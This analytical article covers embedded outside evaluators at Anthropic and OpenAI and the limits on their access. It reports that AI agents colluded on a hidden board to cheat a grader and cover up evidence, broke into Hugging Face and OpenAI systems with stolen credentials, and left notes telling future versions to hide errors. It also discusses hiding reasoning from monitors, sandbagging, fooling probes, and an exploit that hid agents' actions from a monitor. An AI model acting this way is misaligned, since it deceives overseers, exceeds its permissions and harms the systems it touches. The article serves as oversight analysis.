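A standard language model does a fixed amount of computing for each word it writes, so a long piece of reasoning usually has to go through the written words, where a monitor can read it. But a developer could build a model that repeatedly feeds its internal numbers back into the network before it writes anything. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, warns that competition may push developers towards designs that abandon human-readable reasoning.

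Suppose a coding agent takes twenty steps to work out how to switch off a log that records its actions. Some of those steps would probably appear in its chain-of-thought under the standard design, but under the looping design the chain-of-thought could contain a tidy explanation of the coding task without mentioning the log. A monitor that caught every such plan in the old model might catch none in the new one, and an evaluator who didn't know the design had changed would have no particular reason to repeat the test.

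METR could partly work around this by giving a model hard problems and forbidding it to write out any reasoning. A model that still solves them must be doing a lot of reasoning without writing it out. Failure would be weaker evidence that it can't reason this way, because the model might be underperforming on purpose. Anthropic could also confirm in writing whether its models can reason at length without producing text, which would give METR the information it most needs without revealing the rest of the design. There is no public sign that Anthropic has offered to do this.

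It is also unclear whether Anthropic's own risk assessors can see the architecture. If they can, METR's access is less comparable to theirs than the announcement implies. Otherwise, the company's risk reports are also prepared without access to the architecture.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic has compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Like those inspectors, METR's staff work on the premises, see confidential records and get to know the employees, so they can notice a problem as it develops instead of reading about it months later.

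Bank examiners have legal powers that METR's staff lack. A bank can't choose its examiners or make them leave. The examiners can demand records, and their agency can fine the bank or restrict its business. METR is at Anthropic by invitation. If a manager refuses to hand over a document, METR can say so publicly, which might embarrass Anthropic but wouldn't force it to hand the document over. Anthropic can also release a model that METR has concluded is too dangerous to release.

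METR can publish its findings, which gives it an advantage over American bank supervisors. Supervisors generally keep their examination findings confidential, so depositors have to trust that the regulator acted on them. METR has no power to act on what it finds, so most of its leverage comes from publishing, and each redaction weakens it more than it would weaken a bank examiner.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said the comparison with banks "works against" Anthropic because large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He thinks six people with an employee's access will spend most of their time keeping up with an employee's volume of documents and will leave something important unread. In the same article, John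 Strand, who owns another security company, called the deal the best news he had seen all week.

Krell is right that six people are too few to cover the whole company, but METR would struggle to send many more. The earlier estimate put METR's staff at 21 to 50, so the team at Anthropic is already about 12% to 29% of the organisation. METR has also been working on OpenAI's systems. Its new funding will help, but it has to find people with the right skills whom the developers haven't already hired.

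### Is access worth much by itself?

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states a common objection in its title. An evaluator can have a desk and a laptop and still learn little, or learn a lot but be unable to show it to anyone.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, raises a version of this worry in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), which she wrote in a personal capacity. She thinks it is too early to talk about verifying developers' safety claims, because most of them are too vague to prove or disprove. She argues that outside investigators should instead work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risks, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as they can.

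She gives three reasons for publishing the evidence as well as the verdict. Developers could learn from one another's safety work, which they find hard to share in private. Scientists who don't profit from faster AI could join the discussion. And outsiders could judge the evaluators, making it harder for a developer to get away with hiring a friendly one.

The November assessment falls well short of that standard, as METR admits. Cotra accepts that trade secrets will always force some compromise. A partial remedy would be to let a second evaluator see the unredacted evidence and say publicly whether it reached the same conclusion. Outsiders would then no longer be relying on METR alone, though they still wouldn't know what the evidence was.

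Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An embedded investigation is particularly hard to repeat because nobody outside the company can see the same records.

### Weak tests

Even a fully independent evaluator is limited to the tests that exist. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether results apply outside the exact settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively. Results are even worse for groups of interacting agents, because many more things can vary.

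Models that recognise tests make this harder still, and Apollo Research (2026) concludes that evaluating such models requires deeper access, including white-box access. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching.

One of the better arguments for embedding evaluators in a company is that they may be able to read records of what its models did during ordinary work, when the models had less reason to suspect a test, and ask the engineers what went wrong. Outside evaluators have to rely mostly on staged tests. METR can also test the company's defences, which doesn't require knowing what Claude intends. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new weaknesses.

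The existing tests do have some value. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat at a task, they aren't doing it to further a long-term goal beyond that task.

### Dependence on the host

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that developers "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. METR's earlier work supports him. Companies taking part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could withdraw at any time for any reason, and could redact any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were redacted without a note. The October terms allow METR to dispute redactions in public, but it still has to decide whether a particular redaction is worth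 a dispute with Anthropic.

METR's record suggests that it is still willing to criticise Anthropic. In the original version of a review published in May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access. METR disagreed with the company again in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It accepted that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought that those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

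But these arguments were about reasoning and thresholds, and Anthropic could tolerate them. METR hasn't yet had to publish a finding that would stop a major release or upset investors while Anthropic prepares to go public.

Anthropic also depends on METR, though to a lesser extent. It has told the public that METR is watching, so removing METR after a damaging report would look terrible. That protects METR only while people are paying attention, and it does less for SecureBio, whose damaging report might never be published. Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluation and specify how extensive it must be. An evaluator with a legal right to be there could publish a damaging report without risking its access to the next model.

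## OpenAI's contracts with four evaluators

OpenAI had outside evaluators working in its offices in July 2026, almost three months before Anthropic announced its deal with METR. Three of them were studying how OpenAI's own agents had come to attack another company. In November OpenAI signed longer agreements with four organisations. These give the evaluators some material that developers had rarely shared before, but OpenAI has a large say in which models and employees they see and can keep a good deal out of their reports.

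### The breach at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. Most or all of the agents behind the breach had tasks from ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw. The investigators later estimated that around 30% to 40% of the programs could not be broken into this way, as a reader noted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*.

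Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that around 1,200 agents worked together to cheat on a test. They found a way to get a passing answer but believed the grading software would reject answers reached by the wrong route. This belief was wrong about OpenAI's grader but reasonable, because the published version of the test does penalise such answers. On a hidden message board, the agents shared ways to spy on the grader and cover up the evidence. The attack on Hugging Face was part of this research.

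The agents also got into a cluster of OpenAI's computers and obtained keys and credentials, which exposed some of the company's internal data to the public internet. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents had been breaking into one system after another for two months without anyone realising.

OpenAI attributes the breach mainly to an internal-only research model, about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, that was running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model as a prototype that the company did not intend to release.

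### Six days with the logs

OpenAI invited three outsiders to investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was working for METR under contract. The terms caused some disagreement inside OpenAI. Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, argued that METR wouldn't get enough access.

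The team at first had two days, starting on 29 July, but OpenAI asked them back twice to deal with unanswered questions, which made six days in all. They could read the logs only in OpenAI's offices, and Cotra said they stayed until ten each night. They learned how the agents had organised themselves, one of the report's main findings, only on their last day, in mid-August.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 7 and 13 July. The limit may have been slightly looser, because Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. Either way, the investigators could study only part of a two-month episode. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, thinks the damage the agents did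 to OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important than the part OpenAI let the team examine.

According to the LessWrong discussion, the team also had a fixed list of seven questions and couldn't run the model that did most of the hacking. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had proposed, shortly after the breach became public, that independent investigators of serious incidents should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Without this access, the team could describe what the agents did, but couldn't trace the behaviour to their training or test whether they would have gone further in slightly different conditions.

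OpenAI eventually shared more than 1,000 very long transcripts. Nobody could have read them all in six days, so the team gave most of the analysis to AI agents. The agents mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the breach. The analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing at OpenAI's public prices, and OpenAI covered the cost.

The AI analysts were too trusting. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with an innocent-sounding description. The first AI analyst described this without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. A second AI analyst, which the team asked to check the case, suggested the first might have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. The researchers didn't notice Sol lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident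 they would have caught it if it had. A model from another developer would have been a useful check, though it is unclear whether OpenAI's terms allowed using one.

OpenAI had much more influence over the result through the dates, the questions and the time it allowed than through redaction. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from what they note in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They may also have had reason to be tactful, since they acknowledge in a footnote that their work depends on "strong working relationships with companies".

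### The pilot on OpenAI's monitoring

METR and Redwood also each sent one researcher to the same offices from 21 July to 11 August for a separate project, to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents for misaligned behaviour. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. CNA reports that OpenAI employees accompanied them and that they worked on company devices that never left the building. The researchers found flaws, which OpenAI says it has fixed, but they had not verified the fixes.

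OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR has said that OpenAI removed some findings. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions. Readers therefore know that findings are missing, but not what kind or whether they would change their view.

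METR and Redwood said they didn't intend the pilot to make OpenAI's monitoring fully transparent to the public, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. Both said they expected more openness in future evaluations. Withholding the details of security holes is sensible, because they would help anyone who wanted to get around the monitor, but it doesn't justify hiding the fact that something was redacted. An evaluator can tell readers that OpenAI removed a technical example, and whether the conclusion depends on it, without describing the security hole.

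### OpenAI's principles for assessors

On 22 September, ten days after Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment, OpenAI published what it wanted from outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the document, by Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside safety experts, starts by defining two terms. A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, with its conditions, assumptions and limits stated. A safety case is a structured argument, built from such claims, that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity such as training a model or using it internally.

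"This model doesn't interfere with its monitor during internal coding work" is closer to a safety claim than "Our model is safe", which wouldn't count as one. OpenAI would also need to specify the monitor, the period covered and its assumptions, such as that the monitor sees every action. An assessor could then search the logs for a counterexample, or show that some actions never reach the monitor. Claims this specific would largely address Cotra's complaint about vagueness.

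OpenAI wants assessors to check whether the evidence for a safety case is sound, whether staff followed its conditions, and whether training rewarded models for deception or for getting around restrictions. It also wants them to test its safeguards with grey-box access and to study how agents behave around access controls and sandboxes in realistic settings.

Under the principles, developers get time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, and they may request redactions. This delay is normal in computer security, where publishing a flaw before it is fixed would help attackers. It makes less sense when an assessor finds that a company trained its model badly, because there may be no quick fix. Without a deadline, the developer could use the rule to put off an embarrassing report.

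### The agreements of 16 November

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies model behaviour, and Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. ITPro reports that the state of California sued OpenAI the same week, alleging 80 incidents of "loss of control". An evaluator's report could become evidence in such a case, which gives OpenAI's lawyers another reason to want control over its contents.

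Apollo's and Transluce's terms are known in the most detail.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months; no start date announced | Six weeks from early December |
| Staff | Six | Number not given |
| Subject | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Models | Selected released and unreleased models, including versions saved during training | A handful, including at least one internal-only model |
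| Payment | Not mentioned in press accounts | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| People OpenAI approves | The OpenAI employees that Apollo can speak to | Transluce's embedded staff |
| Publication | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Possible redactions | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

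Apollo will examine four claims: that training didn't encourage models to undermine OpenAI's controls, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. There is some reason to doubt the first claim. OpenAI found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes with instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

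To investigate, Apollo will get relevant code, training data and records of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. These records include the model's reasoning and the reward it received, so Apollo could see if a model hid a mistake and still got a high reward. The access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad, though Apollo would struggle to check this without seeing the material.

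METR has two projects. The first is a search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's commitment that METR will set its own priorities within the limits of that run and the agreed access. METR will be able to question versions of the model saved at different points in the run and read the monitoring records. METR and OpenAI have reached only a preliminary agreement on the second project, another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

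Press accounts don't give the number of METR staff or the length of their placement. METR's usual rule against payment presumably applies. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI acknowledged, in a footnote to its announcement, that the first project is narrower than the assessment METR proposed in October. METR had wanted about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions would have.

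Transluce's agreement has an unusually clear appeals process. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff first raise a disagreement with their contact at OpenAI, and can then escalate it to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that doesn't work, they can go to the committee directly. Transluce can also ask for more access during the six weeks. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what it got and how any refusal affected its conclusions. Anthropic's deal with METR is not known to include equivalent terms.

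### What Transluce can't publish

Transluce's staff will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about it, which affects the report. In a hypothetical example, OpenAI has a test for deception, and Transluce builds a harder one covering the same situations.

| | Released model | Internal-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Deceives in OpenAI's test | 2% of runs | 2% of runs |
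| Deceives in Transluce's test | 3% of runs | 20% of runs |
| Public report | Can include both figures, subject to redaction | Can't include either figure |
| Board committee | Sees both figures | Sees both figures |

Readers of the public report would see that OpenAI's test slightly understates deception and would probably conclude that it works fairly well. The committee would know that, in the newer model, the same test finds only a tenth of the deception that Transluce found. The public report could look the same if the newer model had instead scored 3%, so readers can't infer anything, good or bad, about internal-only models from their omission.

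Transluce can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. This permission may cover the ban as well as individual redactions, but readers would learn only that something was missing. The announcement does not specify whether Transluce could publish the figures if OpenAI released the model before the report came out.

The report could still be useful. If one of OpenAI's automated graders marks evasive answers as honest, Transluce can demonstrate the fault on a released model and publish the example. It can also describe which tests it reviewed and what they fail to cover. It could use released models to check some of OpenAI's own findings and publish the results. For example, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that reason a lot about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that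 scored better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so OpenAI thinks the scores remain useful for comparing models.

OpenAI has understandable reasons for the ban. Competitors could learn from test results what it is about to launch, and an unfinished model may change a lot before release. But a model can do harm while it is still internal. The prototype behind the Hugging Face breach was internal-only, so if Transluce had tested it under these terms in the spring, Transluce could not have warned the public. It could have warned the board committee, which is an advantage over sending the full findings only to the managers responsible for the model.

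### Talking to employees

Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless it verifies the information independently or gets a company attestation, in which OpenAI formally confirms that it is true. For example, if an engineer says that one training run rewarded a model for answers that hid a mistake, Apollo can look for the run's records and publish the finding if they support it. If the records are outside its agreed access, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the claim. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't repeat what the engineer said.

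The rule is useful because engineers may misremember or know only part of a story, and a formal statement from the company is stronger evidence than a casual remark. But OpenAI can refuse to confirm the findings it likes least. The company also learns from a request for confirmation what someone on its staff has been discussing, and in a small team it may easily guess who.

Employees have reason to worry about that. In September OpenAI's security team called in three outspoken safety researchers, Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The company fired them a week later. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, gives both sides' accounts.

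OpenAI suspected that the three had leaked details of its model architectures to an outside safety researcher. According to Balesni, the company's investigators named Greenblatt, who had worked on the Hugging Face inquiry. The Information had reported on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking, and OpenAI began investigating the leak within weeks. OpenAI says the three broke "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. Some of them had set their chats with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal to disappear. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason it fired them.

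The three researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable, and that he had removed the company's secrets from it. Korbak was on the team OpenAI had assigned to work with METR on the inquiry, and he had talked to Greenblatt on both OpenAI's internal Slack and Signal. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself wasn't the problem. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

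Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and any messages that have disappeared can't be checked. Even if OpenAI is right, its other employees don't know exactly what the three did wrong, so it is safest for them to avoid informal contact with evaluators. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear is easy to believe because he had an official role in the inquiry and still lost his job, he says, for dealing with a third party through "unsanctioned channels".

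The November terms give staff a clearer rule. OpenAI keeps a list of employees that Apollo's assessors may talk to, and Apollo can suggest additions. If someone who isn't on the list approaches an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This protects secrets, but it prevents unlisted employees from raising concerns with Apollo in private. Suggesting additions helps only when Apollo already knows who has something to tell it. Anthropic's deal with METR is more open on this point.

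### How far this is from Altman's promise

Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", but the first agreements don't provide it, as Transluce itself says. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo has called its pilot an ambitious first step but thinks a truly independent assessment needs an employee's level of access, including any data, logs and documents a developer might prefer to hide. Both evaluators have good reason to stay on friendly terms with OpenAI, so their statements count for more than those of its critics.

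Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's Slack, where employees discuss problems with one another. She also thinks that only two of the four can talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says an assessor may be able to talk with its researchers and engineers, depending on what the evaluation needs.

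Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate and can set different terms for each. Different terms are reasonable, because a review of alignment tests needs different material from a study of one training run. OpenAI's final say is harder to defend, particularly when it can also limit an evaluator's access and redact the evidence the evaluator finds.

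OpenAI replies that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and help establish best practices. The industry has not agreed on a standard, but evaluators had published their minimum conditions two months earlier, and OpenAI could have started from those. Ahmad says the company is giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims.

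OpenAI's better argument is that it needs to protect its trade secrets, since it can't take back an idea once a competitor has it. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, replies that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI made the agreements at all and thinks it chose credible partners, but he says it has not kept Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its White House Accord commitments and did not mention the promise. The agreements plausibly satisfy the Accord, which is a weaker commitment.

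The agreements are a clear improvement on what evaluators could see at the start of 2026. Evaluators can use training data and logs to answer questions that they can't answer by testing a finished model. For instance, John Steidley of Palisade Research has explained that evaluators need them to find out whether a developer trained a model to do well on a shutdown-resistance test. Apollo should be able to check this sort of thing within its agreed scope, even without a Slack login.

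Many safety researchers, including Apollo's, believe permanent outside observers could have prevented the Hugging Face breach. That seems optimistic, because OpenAI's own employees missed the activity for two months, and outsiders would have had to look where the staff weren't looking. Of the new projects, METR's search for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed comes closest to doing this.

As of early December 2026, there is no sign of results from these projects or of changes to their terms. Transluce's six-week project runs until at least mid-January 2027, and Apollo's four-month project until at least mid-March. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, which would involve broader and deeper access, but they have not finalised the details.

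## Goodfire: a contract in place of a purchase

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI and Goodfire discussed a deal for OpenAI to buy Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Instead, Goodfire became one of the four organisations that signed contracts with OpenAI in November. Its contract places Goodfire researchers inside OpenAI and leaves the company free to work for OpenAI's rivals.

### What Goodfire does

Goodfire works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from the computations inside it. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, founded DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. In 2024 Goodfire described itself as a public benefit corporation, a business that commits to a public purpose as well as profit.

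Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* uses a ChatGPT update from April 2025 to explain why developers might want such tools. The update made ChatGPT flatter users extravagantly and urge them to act impulsively. OpenAI had tested it before release, but the problem became apparent only when users reported it. Goodfire argues that testing the model's outputs gave OpenAI little idea of what the training was changing inside the model.

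Ai2 (2026), a research institute that publishes its models along with their training data, reports that preference training made its Olmo model more capable overall but also more willing to answer harmful requests, such as a request for dangerous instructions presented as part of a story. Preference training shows a model pairs of replies and teaches it to favour the better one. Goodfire traced part of the problem to pairs in which the preferred reply went along with a harmful request and the rejected reply didn't. It then tested changes to the data that were meant to restore the refusals without losing the other improvements. Ai2 gives no figures for how well the changes worked.

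The same method can predict some changes before a full training run, including changes nobody has thought to test for. In one harmless example, it showed that the training had made Olmo more likely to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish.

Goodfire could do all this because Ai2 publishes the individual training examples, the training recipes and versions of the model saved during training. OpenAI keeps most of that material secret, so Goodfire needs permission to do similar work on OpenAI's models.

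### How much of a model can anyone read?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher formerly at OpenAI, argued that models are much easier to understand than most specialists had thought. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* illustrates his argument with one neuron, one of the small units that make up a network. The neuron responded to foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, which looked like an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata concluded that it detects pointy objects, because it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a snail's shell.

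In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so the result depends much more on what he counts as one meaning. A preliminary count for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, was roughly 90%. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work important but warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

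Neel Nanda, who works on AI at Google DeepMind, doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture this way. A neuron that detects pointy objects might also play a part in a dangerous plan when it fires together with others. Goodfire may therefore be able to find a warning sign inside a customer's model, but it can't certify that it has found them all.

### The talks

The public account of the talks comes from The Information, which cites unnamed sources for the offer itself. Its *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was investigating its agents' security breaches. Its *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

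The Chinese technology site IT之家, which summarises the reporting, adds that a senior OpenAI executive proposed either buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making another commercial deal. Goodfire had raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation in February, a few months earlier, so the proposed price was more than four times that valuation. However, a proposal made in conversation is much less firm than a signed offer, and a figure like this helps Goodfire the next time it raises money.

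Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. Their decision kept the tools on the market, but the reported reason was commercial. Nothing in the reporting suggests that they were trying to protect Goodfire's independence as a judge of OpenAI's safety.

Goodfire sells a platform called Silico, which its *Build AI models the way you write software* describes as a workspace for training and debugging models, with an AI agent that plans and runs experiments. Labenz's *Thinking in Silico* gives a price of $1,000 a month. A large developer would presumably pay far more for Goodfire's researchers and tools adapted to its biggest models.

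### The contract

Goodfire's researchers will use its platform to monitor OpenAI's training runs for unintended behaviour. IT之家 reports that they get deep access to OpenAI's internal models and systems, including signals from inside a model while it trains. Few outside evaluators have had comparable access.

Goodfire calls the main part of the work "model forensics". In a hypothetical case, a coding model learns during training to pass tests by tampering with them. Its written reasoning looks normal, so OpenAI's usual monitor raises no alarm. Goodfire's tools might detect that the model's internal activity resembles activity from earlier cases of cheating. The researchers could then look for the training tasks that rewarded the cheating, and OpenAI could remove those tasks before the run finished.

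According to OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, the "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns during the work. Press accounts don't give the length of the placement, the number of staff or a price. They also don't mention a promised final report or limits on what OpenAI can remove from Goodfire's publications, though Apollo and Transluce have described both for their own agreements.

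### What the choice meant for everyone else

| | If OpenAI had bought Goodfire | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Owns the tools and employs the researchers | Gets their help, but has to share them with other customers |
| Rival developers | Must buy from a competitor, if it will sell | Can still buy from Goodfire |
| The public | Learns what OpenAI chooses to publish | Should get some findings from Goodfire, on terms that aren't public |

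The contract was probably a good deal for OpenAI. It gets the help it wanted without spending $5 billion, and it can presumably stop if the tools disappoint. A purchase would have given it more control over the technology but not necessarily over the people, one of whom, Cammarata, has already left OpenAI once.

The drawback for OpenAI is that Goodfire may use what it learns there to help a competitor. The risk is greater than with a nonprofit like METR, because Goodfire plans to sell to several developers. A contract can forbid Goodfire's staff from revealing the design of OpenAI's next model. It is harder to decide who owns a general lesson that Goodfire might learn at OpenAI and then build into Silico, such as a better way to detect cheating in very large models.

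Rivals benefit from that kind of lesson. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* argues that independent interpretability research across several developers speeds up progress. If Goodfire learns to spot a fault at OpenAI and the same fault exists elsewhere, Goodfire's other customers could find it sooner. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, it could still have published the method, but it would have had less reason to.

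The public's gain is less certain. In the Olmo case, anyone can download the training data and check Goodfire's explanation. If Goodfire publishes a similar finding about an OpenAI model, readers will have to trust that Goodfire traced the fault correctly and that OpenAI let it describe the important parts.

### Supplier or assessor?

OpenAI presents all four organisations as independent evaluators. In the announcement, quoted by ITPro, it argues that public reporting from independent assessments can give people "a clearer view" of how developers manage risks. But it describes Goodfire's job as monitoring training runs, debugging and alignment, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own staff.

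That doesn't fit very well with OpenAI's 2025 description of independent testing as open-ended work in which outside teams use their own methods to reach a claim or assessment about what a model can do. Goodfire brings its own methods, but the main product of its work will be a better-behaved model. In its own announcement, as reported by IT之家, Goodfire also emphasises finding unintended behaviour and helping to improve alignment and safety. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work and is glad that OpenAI is getting the help, and he seems right on both points.

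Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI fired, made a similar complaint about the whole programme. According to Boise State Public Radio, he argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors get an employee's level of access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Hiring Goodfire for a specific job is reasonable, but it becomes a problem if OpenAI later cites Goodfire's presence as evidence that outsiders have checked its models.

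A supplier that also assesses the model has a conflict of interest. If Goodfire helps to repair a fault and OpenAI then asks it whether the model is safe, Goodfire is assessing its own work. It also wants OpenAI to remain a customer. The evaluators' open letter of September ruled out business ties of this kind.

There is also a more technical problem. Goodfire has used a probe on a model's internal activity to reduce hallucinations. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* explains that the probe helps steer the model while it answers and provides a reward signal in further training. Critics worry that a model trained this way will learn to fool the probe. The invented figures below show how this would affect an assessment, comparing a model before training with two possible results of training it against the probe.

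| Per 1,000 answers | False answers | False answers the probe catches |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 90 |
| After training, if the model became more accurate | 10 | 9 |
| After training, if the model learned to fool the probe | 60 | 9 |

The probe detects nine false answers in each of the two trained models, although one gives six times as many false answers as the other. An assessor who relied on the probe couldn't tell them apart. Checking the answers against known facts would reveal the difference, and a second probe not used in the training might too. The problem is worse for deception, because there may be no known answers to check against.

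OpenAI and Goodfire haven't announced whether they will train models against Goodfire's detectors. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, told Labenz that developers should avoid some training techniques because the risk of problems is too high. If the two companies use some detectors in training, they could reserve others for testing, preferably by an evaluator who has no part in the repairs.

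People who repair a model can still tell the public useful things about it, and may know its faults better than anyone. METR and Redwood also gave OpenAI a list of faults to fix after their summer pilot, including an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from the monitor, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. But they hadn't built the monitor and weren't selling a replacement, so they had less reason to play down its faults or exaggerate them.

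### Anthropic's stake

Anthropic owns a small part of Goodfire. PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’* reports that Anthropic made its first investment in another startup when it joined Goodfire's funding round in April 2025. Amodei said at the time that mechanistic interpretability was "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable.

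IT之家 puts Anthropic's investment at $1 million, which was 2% of the money raised in the round. The round's investors bought only part of Goodfire, so this investment must have given Anthropic less than 2% of the company. Even at a price of $5 billion, that stake would have been worth less than $100 million, and probably much less.

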